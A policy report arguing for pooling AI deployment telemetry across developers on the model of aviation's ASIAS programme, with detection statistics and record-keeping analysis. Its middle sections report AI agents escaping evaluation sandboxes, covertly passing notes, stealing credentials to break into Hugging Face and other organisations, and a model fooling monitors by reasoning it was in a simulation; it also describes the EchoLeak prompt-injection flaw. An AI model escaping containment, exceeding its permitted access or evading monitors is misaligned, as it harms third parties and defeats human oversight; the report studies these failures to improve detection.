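# Pooling AI deployment telemetry across developers on the model of aviation data partnerships

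## How airlines pool flight data, and what an AI version would be

Since 2007, US airlines have shared records of their everyday flights through a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). An outside body removes the identities, studies the combined data and returns its findings to the industry, with the aim of finding hazards before they cause an accident. AI companies hold comparable records of how their systems behave in everyday use, but they mostly study only their own. This report is about whether they could pool those records as the airlines do, and whether the results would justify the effort.

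Telemetry means the records a system produces in use, including conversation logs, a model's calls to outside tools, errors, safety-filter triggers and usage counts. A developer builds an AI model. A deployer, such as a bank with a chatbot on its website, offers or uses a product built on a model, often one made by another company. A pool is any arrangement for analysing telemetry from several developers and deployers together, even if the raw data is never stored in one place. The steward is the body that contributors trust to hold or query the pool under rules they have agreed on. In aviation, the steward is the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government.

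### From the cockpit to the safety team

Airlines send ASIAS digital data from flight recorders and written safety reports that pilots and other staff file voluntarily. Airlines once consulted the recorders mainly after crashes but now download their data routinely. Staff can often explain why an aircraft did what its instruments recorded. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official who holds a commercial pilot's licence, describes how he once clipped the edge of the controlled airspace around a busy airport. Another radio call had drowned out the part of the instruction that said to stay clear. Radar would have shown that his aircraft was in the wrong place, but not that he had missed part of the instruction.

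MITRE strips out details such as aircraft tail numbers and the names in safety reports, then joins the airlines' material to radar tracks, weather records and air traffic controllers' reports. This reconstructs a single flight from several sources, with nothing to show whose flight it was. According to a report to Congress by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which launched ASIAS with the industry, airlines at first refused to provide data unless it stayed on servers in their own data centres, which made the analysis slow and awkward (FAA, 2020). They accepted a central system only once they trusted the programme. They agreed to merging records flight by flight in 2015, eight years after the programme started.

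Analysts turn the combined data into three main products: directed studies, which investigate the causes of one hazard; benchmarks, which let an airline compare its own operations with an anonymous industry norm; and metrics, which track a known risk over time. ASIAS finished the first study, on cockpit warnings of high ground, in 2008. Pilots thought many of these warnings were wrong or overcautious, and a crew that hears enough false alarms may ignore a real one. McCollum recounts in *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety* that analysts combined several data sources to find out what was setting off the warnings when aircraft were in no danger.

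Joint teams of government and industry, rather than MITRE, decide what to do about such findings. The chief one is the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which dates from 1997. CAST took up the terrain findings in 2009 and adopted a set of voluntary fixes. The team can then use ASIAS metrics to check whether a fix has worked. In 2014, according to ASIAS's published history, CAST adopted its first fixes that were based entirely on ASIAS data and not prompted by an accident or incident.

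### Thirteen years at Denver

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, which alerts crews to nearby aircraft with a traffic advisory and instructs them to climb or descend at once with a resolution advisory. At Denver International Airport, two parallel runways, 16L and 16R, are only 2,600 feet apart. After the airport completed a runway project in 2004, crews approaching these runways began to receive many resolution advisories. According to FAA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II (TCAS II) Alerts* (2022), the system's designers had not allowed for aircraft flying side by side at that spacing into an airport a mile above sea level.

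CAST recommended in 2010 that the FAA change operating practices at Denver. In June 2019 controllers began to keep converging aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically. Resolution advisories became less frequent in that phase of the approach but more frequent on the final stretch, so the overall rate barely changed. In about 17% of operations, crews had switched off resolution advisories while the aircraft were still converging, and on about a fifth of approaches they switched them off after receiving one. The FAA worried that pilots were becoming desensitized to the advisories at other airports too.

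In 2022, ASIAS analysts supported a joint FAA and industry team that assessed the collision risk. The team's work led to a new approach path to runway 16R, angled three degrees off the runway's line, that took effect on 30 November 2023. According to the FAA's *Planned Implementation of 3° Lateral Offset Approaches Serving Runway 16R*, studies had shown that the offset would prevent the advisories and let crews leave the system fully on.

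The hazard took thirteen years to fix, even though everyone responsible already knew about it. The failed attempt of 2019 accounts for some of the delay. In 2022, experts inside and outside government told The Colorado Sun that another reason was that airlines had objected to changes that would reduce the airport's runway capacity, and to alternative routes that would take more time and fuel. ASIAS had no power to overrule them. A pool can establish that a hazard exists and test whether a remedy works, but somebody else has to be willing to pay for the remedy, and there is no reason to expect AI companies to be more willing than airlines.

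### The terms on which airlines take part

ASIAS lists the principles that its contributors agree to. They submit data voluntarily, and nobody may use it to punish or for any purpose other than finding, monitoring and reducing system-wide safety problems. MITRE de-identifies the data it receives, and all participants can see how the programme uses it. Each contributor still owns its data, and other participants cannot access it directly. Federal law also protects voluntarily submitted safety information.

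These terms exclude some people who have good reasons to see the data. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2021), the US transport department's watchdog, found that the FAA did not give its airline inspectors national trend information that could have improved their oversight. It also found no robust process for prioritizing requests for analysis. Accident investigators may ask only about specific airline accidents, and the board that governs ASIAS must approve each request.

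In return, contributors learn things they cannot learn from their own records. NBAA, the US business-aviation association, tells its members that many operators generate too little data to understand their own risks.

The programme began with a few airlines, though accounts differ on the number. Edward Walsh, who managed ASIAS at MITRE, told McCollum that four airlines initially agreed to share data. According to the programme's own history, seven airlines signed memoranda of understanding in 2007. The figures probably differ because an airline can sign a memorandum before it hands over any data, although neither account addresses the difference.

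ASIAS grew from fewer than one million digital flight records in 2007 to more than 31 million by 2020, when it also held some 500,000 safety reports. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, gives the newest figures: more than 250 participants in 2024, up from 42 in 2012, and data from more than 32 million flights. Only 45 of the participants are airlines, but they account for about 99% of US airline operations. This coverage matters more than the totals because it means that an industry norm describes nearly the whole industry.

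The effect of ASIAS on flight safety is hard to measure because the program took over when accidents had already become too rare to learn much from. The best-known figure in this area, an 83% fall in the fatal accident rate of US commercial aviation, does not measure that effect. CAST reported the fall in the autumn of 2007, just as ASIAS was starting up, and the improvement came from an earlier method, the close study of past accidents. The case for ASIAS is based on particular hazards that were found and fixed.

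### A hazard that the benchmark missed

At least one hazard went unfixed even though airlines were pooling their data. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. PSA contributed to ASIAS and reviewed ASIAS data every month, although new data took three to six months to appear. The airline had seen no heightened risk of a collision with helicopters there.

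The benchmark figures would have looked reassuring. From February 2020 to February 2025, flights near the airport had 13.9 resolution advisories per 10,000, against a national average of 21.7. But TCAS suppresses resolution advisories below 900 feet during descent, so that rate excluded close calls near the runway. About half the airliners using the airport did not record the milder traffic advisories, and the Army had no programme for monitoring flight data from its helicopters. Radar data, however, showed that airliners and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 of those cases, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

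ASIAS supplied those radar counts to the investigators in the weeks after the crash. The NTSB found that the FAA had no standard way of defining or tracking such encounters before the crash, and Price (2026) notes in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that the first estimates of them conflicted with later ones. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the absence of effective data sharing and analysis among the FAA, aircraft operators and other organisations as a contributing factor. FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame* reported that a year after the crash the NTSB's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, was still pressing the FAA for "a simple definition of what a close call is". Aviation has standard instruments and a century of practice, yet it still lacked an agreed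 definition of a near miss (an event that could have caused harm but did not), so the organisers of an AI pool should expect to spend a good deal of their early effort on definitions.

### Pooling, reporting and warning

In *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, James Higgins, a professor of aviation at the University of North Dakota, argues for copying the airlines. He observes that AI companies work on safety separately and mostly react to mistakes, as early aviation did. He proposes a body like CAST that would bring together AI companies, regulators and academics. Every AI product would have a button for reporting false or unsafe output to both the company and the shared body. That body would also collect and analyse data generated by the AI systems.

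The analogy is reasonable, but it oversimplifies the aviation side. Airlines give their safety data to a steward, on condition that no rival can see whose it is. This is more guarded than Higgins's account, in which airlines decided early on not to compete over safety and to share their safety data openly. An AI company deciding whether to join would be considering the more guarded arrangement. The proposal also combines a report button, which collects complaints about particular outputs, with aggregated system data. Only the aggregated data would be a pool in the sense used here.

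The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (12 May 2026) aims to distinguish these three mechanisms. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its brief defines information sharing as a continuing exchange in which participants both give and receive safety findings, threat intelligence and lessons learned. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a government authority that a qualifying event has happened, which the law usually requires. Incident response is containing the event and recovering from it.

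Pooled telemetry resembles information sharing in being continuous and voluntary, but it fits none of these definitions exactly. A company that shares a warning has already found a problem in its own data and decided that others should know. In a pool, companies give access to routine records, including records of sessions in which nothing went wrong, and analysts later look for problems across everybody's data. Including the uneventful sessions lets analysts measure total use, which they need to calculate failure rates. Warnings and incident reports don't normally include that figure. Ten cases of an AI agent deleting the wrong files would be alarming in a thousand sessions and barely detectable in a billion.

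So far, members of the Frontier Model Forum have built an exchange of warnings. Under a March 2025 agreement, they share information about vulnerabilities (such as ways to get around a model's safeguards), threats to their models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use this information only for listed safety and security purposes. The Forum reports that the exchange has led to concrete improvements at member firms, but does not describe any. It considers voluntary channels like this one better suited than mandatory reporting to near misses and early signs of trouble.

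Other efforts collect incidents. MITRE runs a website where anyone can submit an AI incident, and it considers submitters' organisations for membership of a trusted group that receives the protected data. MITRE likens the approach to ASIAS, but the site collects nothing like the flight-recorder data from uneventful flights. In August 2026 a group including Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat put forward a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would also collect reports of events rather than routine data. Its members would confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses. They would have four business days to report an incident to the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary account, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

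No pool of routine telemetry across AI developers appears to exist. Even confidential sharing of AI operational failures, a more modest step, is recent. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), which announces the draft, states that no broadly adopted community framework exists for such sharing. Compared with the parts of ASIAS, the gaps look like this.

| Part of ASIAS | AI counterpart | Does it exist across companies? |
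|---|---|---|
| Flight-recorder data from routine flights | Conversation logs, usage counts and agent traces (step-by-step records of what an AI agent read, decided and did with its tools) | None; companies hold their own |
| Safety reports from pilots and controllers | Reports of failures and near misses from users, staff and deployers | In part: MITRE's incident site; SAFE is a proposal |
| Government radar and weather records | An independent record of ordinary AI use | None of comparable reach |
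| MITRE as steward | A body that developers and deployers both trust with telemetry | None |
| Benchmarks against an industry norm | Failures per session or per hour of agent work, compared with the norm for all contributors | None based on pooled telemetry |
| CAST, which chooses fixes and monitors them | A joint team of developers, deployers and government | None; the Frontier Model Forum has only company members |

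Companies could fill most of these gaps by agreement, except the lack of an equivalent to radar. The government tracks aircraft whether or not an airline contributes anything, so ASIAS analysts can compare an airline's records with a source the airline does not control. At Washington, radar data revealed the close encounters that cockpit alerts had missed. An AI pool would have to rely largely on what each contributor chose to log, so it would lack any event that a company's software never recorded.

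## What a shared pool could detect that one company cannot

Even with that limit, studying several companies' records together could help in four ways. Analysts could gather usable numbers of failures that are too rare for one company to count, recognise weaknesses that several companies' models share, and connect the activity of one person or group across providers. Each company could also learn whether its own failure rate was normal. The benefit of counting rare failures is the easiest to quantify.

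### Six developers and a doubled failure rate

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, six developers of equal size each see a particular failure, such as an agent deleting files its user wanted to keep, once a week on average. Then a change in some widely used software doubles the rate at all six. How likely is anyone to notice within a week?

Rare events that happen independently of each other follow the Poisson distribution. If the average is λ events a week, the probability of exactly k events in a given week is

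P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is k × (k − 1) × … × 1. A safety team has to pick the count at which it raises an alarm. Suppose it will accept a false alarm in at most 1% of ordinary weeks. For one developer, an ordinary week brings four or more events 1.9% of the time, which is too often, and five or more 0.4% of the time. So the team must wait for five. Once the average has doubled to two, the chance of reaching five is

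1 − e^(−2) × (1 + 2 + 2²/2! + 2³/3! + 2⁴/4!) = 1 − 7e^(−2) ≈ 0.053

The developer therefore has about a 5% chance of detecting the doubling that week. For the pool, with a baseline of six events a week, the same calculation sets the alarm threshold at 13.

| Situation | Average events per week | Alarm at | Chance of an alarm that week |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer, ordinary week | 1 | 5 | 0.4% |
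| One developer, rate doubled | 2 | 5 | 5% |
| Pool, ordinary week | 6 | 13 | 0.9% |
| Pool, rate doubled at all six | 12 | 13 | 42% |
| Pool, rate doubled at one developer | 7 | 13 | 2.7% |

Comparing 42% with 5% slightly overstates the pool's advantage, because the six developers could also watch their own counts and tell each other about alarms. At least one of them would then raise an alarm 28% of the time, with a false alarm somewhere in 2.2% of ordinary weeks. An exchange of warnings like the Frontier Model Forum's could achieve this. But the developer that raised the alarm would know only about its own five events and would have no particular reason to suspect a shared cause. The pool's advantage also grows with time. Over four weeks, with the same 1% limit on false alarms for the whole period, a single developer detects the doubling 28% of the time and the pool detects it 96% of the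 time.

When the rate doubles at only one developer, the pool does worse than that developer would alone, as the last row of the table shows. The pooled total rises only from six to seven, and random variation at the other five developers hides the change. The pool's analysts must therefore also test each developer separately, but six tests give six chances of a false alarm. To keep the combined risk below 1%, they would have to raise each developer's threshold to six events, and they would then catch the doubling in only 1.7% of weeks. Companies therefore still need to read their own logs to detect local faults, though the pool can help afterwards by establishing that no other developer has the problem.

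Real failures often come in clusters, because one bad update or badly designed task can cause several at once, and this makes false alarms more common than the formula predicts. The six companies would also need records in compatible formats, and any random noise added to protect users' privacy would distort small counts like these the most.

### One actor, several providers

Tracking one actor across several companies requires matching individual records, whereas counting failures requires only totals. The best-documented need for such matching involves distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's outputs. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published information in 2026 that together revealed Chinese labs using deceptive access to extract outputs on an industrial scale. Chris Meserole,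 who directs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that the information needed to counter such campaigns is scattered across many companies.

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has listed account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts as data that companies could usefully share. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Identical texts give identical codes, so two providers could discover they had received the same prompts without showing them to each other. A campaign that stayed below every provider's alarm threshold might then stand out in the combined data. So far the Forum's members have discussed how to identify distillation but not how to counter it, for fear of competition law.

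Matching one actor's accounts across companies fits the aviation model badly. A steward that removed identities, as MITRE does, would remove the details that link those accounts. A provider that traces a distillation campaign will also want to close the accounts behind it, which conflicts with the airlines' rule against using the data to punish. It would probably be wiser to run this matching under separate rules than to add it to a pool meant for learning about failures.

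### The containment failures of summer 2026

A series of incidents in 2026 allows a rough test of what pooling would have added. Developers measure a model's hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They often switch off some safeguards for these tests and rely on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to contain the model. That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had attacked real organisations during such exercises.

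EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) warns against conflating the two separate causes of these incidents. In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown flaws to escape OpenAI's own test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The other cases arose at Irregular, a testing firm that all three developers used, where a configuration error had left supposedly offline exercises connected to the internet. One fictional target had the same name as a real website, which models attacked.

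OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) supply most of the chronology. OpenAI (2026) covered the Irregular case in a separate statement on 4 August. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) dates Meta's disclosure to 5 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
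| January | An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems during an exercise; Anthropic does not find out until August |
| April | The earliest of three further Anthropic incidents |
| 12–26 May | OpenAI's agents begin leaving each other notes in a shared software store, then use it to reach the internet |
| 4–8 July | Heavy agent activity crashes the store; OpenAI rebuilds it, and the agents get out again |
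| 10–13 July | The agents obtain Hugging Face credentials and break into its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–21 July | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate; it connects the activity to Hugging Face on the 20th and says so publicly on the 21st |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its own logs and finds three incidents |
| 27–30 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular; Irregular notifies OpenAI; Anthropic publishes |
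| 4–5 August | OpenAI and Meta disclose their Irregular cases |

A pool might have revealed the problem in the Irregular cases months earlier. Machines that should have been offline were contacting public internet addresses. Anthropic found all three incidents by the day after it started looking, although the oldest dated from April. The two victims it managed to reach had noticed nothing. The records already existed, and a routine query for such connections in the spring could have exposed the fault. Nobody had thought to run one, though Anthropic could have done so without anybody's help.

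Pooling could have revealed the common cause. Each customer had at most a handful of strange runs, and only someone who could look across customers would have seen that the runs led back to one supplier. Irregular, the supplier, could do so. It told OpenAI on 29 July, five days after Anthropic had identified its own incidents, and mentioned related cases at other labs. So once the first company had found the fault, a pool could have saved the others only days.

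A pool would have helped less with the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI held the relevant logs and had software that checks its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not been running it on these evaluations. OpenAI calculates that the current version of the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. An outside steward would probably not have been faster, and one with the months-long delays of ASIAS would have been too late to help.

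Pooled records might have helped identify the model behind the Hugging Face breach. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events and knew that an AI agent was responsible, but not which model powered it. OpenAI discovered the connection four days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, though accounts differ on how. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI staff did not realise their models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face went public, while according to OpenAI's chronology, a security alert three days after the disclosure led to the discovery. Either way, a shared index of stolen credentials or network addresses could have produced a match sooner.

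The clearest example of a finding that required a combined view came from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models from several labs. OpenAI reports that during the institute's exercises, GPT-5.6 Sol found and used an access token that another lab's agent had left exposed on the internet. From its own logs alone, OpenAI could not have learned where the token came from, and the other lab could not have learned how it was later used. The institute could trace the token because it was running both models.

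The investigations also suggest that the companies' models share a weakness. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face breach, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their notes. Anthropic's models also looked for real targets when they could not reach the fictional ones. In a later, fuller assessment, Anthropic reported that the January model had broken into outside systems after failing to find a way to abort its task. The two companies found separately that agents stuck on a task may start to ignore its limits. Analysts who had both sets of records and knew which tasks were solvable might have recognised the same pattern in both.

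All of this happened in testing, however, so a pool limited to customers' use of finished products would have missed it. A pool could catch such failures only if developers contributed records of unreleased models, which they are likely to guard more closely than anything else they have.

### Failures out of how many?

Total use, the denominator of a failure rate, also matters when there are no failures. Under an approximation called the rule of three, n trials with no failures give 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

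Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that the incidents it describes occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. A developer that had run 3,000 simulations without an incident could conclude only that the rate was probably below one in 1,000. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the developer would have had a 74% chance of seeing no incidents. Showing that the rate is probably below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 simulations without an incident. Six developers could reach that total with 5,000 each, provided that their simulations were similar enough to combine.

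A report of "no failures" must also mean that none happened, not just that none were found. Anthropic's July search covered 141,006 runs and missed a set of transcripts that contained the January incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts with an automated first pass, which flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. This second search found nothing else as severe.

Even the number of failures depends on who is counting. Anthropic counts seven runs as four incidents. Irregular regards the later disclosures by its other customers as reports of the same underlying issue that Anthropic had already reported. A pool could defensibly count runs, incidents or root causes, but it would have to choose one, and the choice could change a company's failure count severalfold.

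The choice of denominator matters as much. Anthropic's runs lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work, and Irregular says that its incidents usually came late, often hundreds of steps into a simulation. If failures build up over long tasks, the rate per session will rise whenever customers give agents longer jobs, even if the agents are no worse. Failures per hour of agent work would be a better measure, though still crude if failures are more likely in the tenth hour than in the first.

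The press coverage that autumn lacked a denominator. In *Scoop*, published by Axios on 26 September, Mills (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken problematic steps. Some came from real use and others from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. The total included unsuccessful attempts, and most incidents had caused no known harm. Mills's sources also said that the companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. Twenty thousand incidents would be 5% of 400,000 runs but 0.004% of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic scanned. The reported total could therefore reflect either a serious loss of control or a low rate of mostly minor trouble.

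Anthropic has published some rates, including that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests, all designed so that the model could not finish the task without escaping. Without results from other companies on comparable tests, nobody can tell whether 1.5% is good. An industry norm would provide a basis for comparison. It would also help a company whose failure rate had suddenly risen work out whether the cause was its own latest update or something affecting every company.

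A norm that ignored how hard each company looks for failures could reward companies for searching less. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, its first reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, Fortune, 2026). It disclosed four more in October, including two it rated as critical but had neither discovered nor disclosed until months after they happened (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). A company that never searched its old logs would have had a better score. Any fair benchmark would have to record the share of logs each contributor had searched, and by what method, alongside its failure rate.

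Joining usage data to incident data could also help detect harm in ordinary use, an argument that predates these events. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) argues for linking three kinds of information: where companies have built models into their products, how people use those products, and what incidents and wider effects follow. In one of its examples, recruitment, if many employers screen CVs with the same few AI systems, a bias in one system will turn away the same applicants at every employer that uses it. Each employer sees only its own rejections. An analyst would need incident data to see the complaints and usage data to trace them to the few systems the employers share.

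Stein and colleagues want governments to lead this work, partly because companies have little incentive to share. The incentive problem may also affect what gets studied. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five leading companies and six universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes deployment issues such as medical and financial uses, misinformation or persuasion. The universities could not easily have filled the gap, since the companies hold the logs. Strauss and colleagues call for structured outside access to telemetry, which goes further than a pool that shares findings only with its contributors.

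### Failures with no precedent

Counting helps with failures that recur, but the worst AI failures may be new or unique, with no earlier rate for comparison. Before July 2026, the number of times groups of AI agents had organised themselves to hack an outside company was presumably zero. According to Mills, some people at OpenAI regard the Hugging Face breach as a one-off. If they are right, pooled data on past breaches would not have predicted it.

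The usual reply is that disasters tend to have milder counterparts, which are common enough to count. The breach had several. OpenAI's agents were exchanging notes by 12 May, had reached the internet by 26 May and had taken administrator-level control of the software store by 26 June. OpenAI later examined a training run that had contributed to the model chiefly responsible, and found that attempts to probe the environment's limits and unauthorised messages between agents had both become more frequent as training went on. Anthropic likewise concluded that its incidents were not a new kind of failure. Its earlier published safety assessments had described milder cases, including a model that searched a computer's running processes for users' credentials.

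The reply is partly persuasive, but both companies had these near misses in their own records and neither foresaw what followed. An OpenAI team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access in late May, yet the leaders who handled the July outage did not recognise the significance of the notes. OpenAI now says that some early signals should have triggered a faster response. It measured the rising trends with monitors that it had improved in hindsight. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. A pool would have given both companies more near misses, but they were already failing to act on the ones they had.

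Pooled AI data would also have a weakness that aviation data does not. A flight recorder registers a steep descent directly, but an AI company's count of near misses may depend on another AI system that reads the logs and can be misled by them. When Anthropic tested new monitors of this type on its incidents, they missed the one in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. The model had repeatedly reasoned that it was inside a simulation, and the monitors treated this as true. Other safeguards would have caught the behaviour, but a pool that relied on such monitors would have recorded Anthropic's most worrying case as an uneventful session. Contributors would do better to count actions, such as connections to outside addresses or uses of credentials that nobody had issued to the agent, than to rely on a monitor's assessment of them.

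If a failure has no milder forms, pooling cannot help before the first case, but it could help prevent a second. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's public statement, with no pool to prompt it, but it chose its own search terms and missed some relevant transcripts. A steward could send every contributor the same query on the same day and ask each one how much of its data it had searched.

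## Which AI records exist, who holds them and whether they can be compared

A steward can query only records that somebody has made and not yet deleted. When people use a chatbot run by the model's developer, that developer holds nearly all the records. Much business use passes through several companies, each of which keeps different records.

### An order for 40 chairs

Suppose an office manager asks an AI purchasing assistant to reorder 40 chairs, and it orders 400. The small software company that built the assistant rents another company's model through a cloud reseller. The assistant's software adds standing instructions and the customer's order history to the request, then sends everything to the reseller, which runs the model. The model outputs a call to the furniture supplier's ordering system, and the software carries it out.

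| Party | What it would typically record | What it would typically not see |
|---|---|---|
| Office manager | The request, the assistant's final message and, a week later, 400 chairs | The added instructions, the call to the ordering system, the model version |
| Software company | All text sent and received, tool calls and their results, the customer's account | The developer's internal changes to the model; whether other companies' products have the same fault |
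| Cloud reseller | The billing account, model, time and amount of text; the text itself if the contract allows | Whether the order was right |
| Model developer | The text and any safety-filter triggers under a direct contract; perhaps only totals through a reseller | Who the user was and what happened after the reply |
| Furniture supplier | An order for 400 chairs from a valid account | That an AI agent placed it |

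Only the office manager knows that 400 was the wrong number, but no one except the software company can easily find out how it came about. The model may have made the same mistake for a hundred other customers, but the developer couldn't tell those orders from correct ones using its own records.

*Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report by Pratt and Tanjaya for the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes the same division across the industry. According to the report, model providers may lack data on how customers use their models, while application companies generate that data but may be unable to share it because of privacy restrictions and competition. A pool made up only of developers would therefore count safety-filter triggers fairly well but actual damage badly, so it needs deployers too.

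### Use that the developer never sees

Developers have no record of some requests. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) report in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved customers zero-retention contracts, under which the developer does not store their data unless the law requires it. A company that runs a model on its own premises may also send the developer no data. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and run it without the developer's knowledge. Pratt and Tanjaya found little evidence that anybody tracks how people use such models or shares that information.

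Open-weight models can still leave records with hosting companies, because many customers rent the models from them. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports that by late 2025 open-weight models accounted for about a third of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to hundreds of models. A pool that recruited hosting companies and services like OpenRouter could cover some of this use, but not models running on people's own machines.

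The missing sessions are unlikely to be a random sample. A hospital or a bank has more reason than most customers to insist on zero retention, and someone planning a crime has reason to run a model at home. The missing sessions may therefore include more than their share of serious failures and misuse. But customers can still keep their own logs when the developer retains nothing. A bank could use its logs to report weekly counts of sessions and failures without releasing any text.

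### What an investigator would need

Explaining a single serious failure takes more detailed records than counts. Ezell and colleagues, who are researchers rather than working investigators, recommend that companies keep three kinds. Activity logs would cover every input and output of each component, including the standing instructions, the web pages or emails the agent read, its written reasoning and its actions. System documents would identify the exact model version and its recent changes. Tool records would show what each tool allowed the agent to do, how the agent got access and what errors occurred.

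Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft fixed after researchers reported it. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. The public information does not show whether Copilot treated the hidden text as a request from its user or identified it as malicious and followed it anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's written reasoning. That reasoning would still be imperfect evidence, because it does not always match how a model reached its answer.

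The records may also be hard to piece together. An agent's instructions can come from the model's provider, the software around the model and the task itself. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that this makes it difficult to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw. Other evidence never enters the logs. For instance, an agent's browser snapshots may not show what the user agreed to in an earlier session.

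Some records are also deleted after a set period. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored prompts and replies for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Companies revise these periods and may set different ones for different products, so a steward would need a current list from every contributor. When Anthropic searched for containment failures in July 2026, it could find one from April because it still had the transcripts of its own tests. Under a 30-day limit, it would already have deleted a customer's session from April unless something had flagged the session at the time.

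A rule of this kind also distorts failure rates, because flagged sessions are kept longer than ordinary ones. After a month, a company may still have records of its failures but not of the uneventful sessions it needs to calculate a rate. Companies could fix this cheaply by keeping a daily count of sessions, by product and model version, for years. These counts contain no conversation text. For full traces, which cost more to store and expose more about users, Ezell and colleagues suggest a default retention period that companies extend when an incident needs investigation, or when agents do riskier work such as helping with financial decisions.

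### Why two companies' counts may not match

Aircraft recorders measure physical quantities, such as altitude, that mean the same thing at every airline, so analysts can apply one threshold to everybody's flights once they have agreed on it. Some AI records are nearly as comparable, such as the time of a request or an error code from a tool. Token counts, the usual measure of the amount of text, are less comparable than they look, because different models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens. Companies also have to decide for themselves what counts as a session and, with even less to go on, what counts as a failed one.

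The published figures also cover different products and people. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, OpenAI's large study of ChatGPT covered consumer accounts and left out under-18s and anyone not logged in. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an academic collaboration with Anthropic, used 249,834 conversations from consumer plans on Claude.ai. It excluded Anthropic's agent products, so it would not include a case in which Claude Code deleted a programmer's files. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) covers Microsoft's workplace assistant and could group conversations by job title and industry, details that a model developer would often lack.

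Filtering can remove the cases a pool would need. Before sharing the Claude.ai conversations, Anthropic removed those that broke its usage policies, fewer than 5% of the total. This was reasonable for a study of how people and AI work together, but a safety analyst would have examined the removed conversations first.

The definition of a conversation can change a rate severalfold. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used more than 1.1 million prompts from 2,626 users of ChatGPT and Gemini. Because people often switch subjects within one chat, the study split long histories into single-topic pieces, which produced about 395,000 conversations. A thousand failures would be 0.09% of those prompts but 0.25% of those conversations. In data from Arena, where users compare two models' answers, each record is one comparison and may be only part of a longer session, according to *Dataset Signatures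 in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026).

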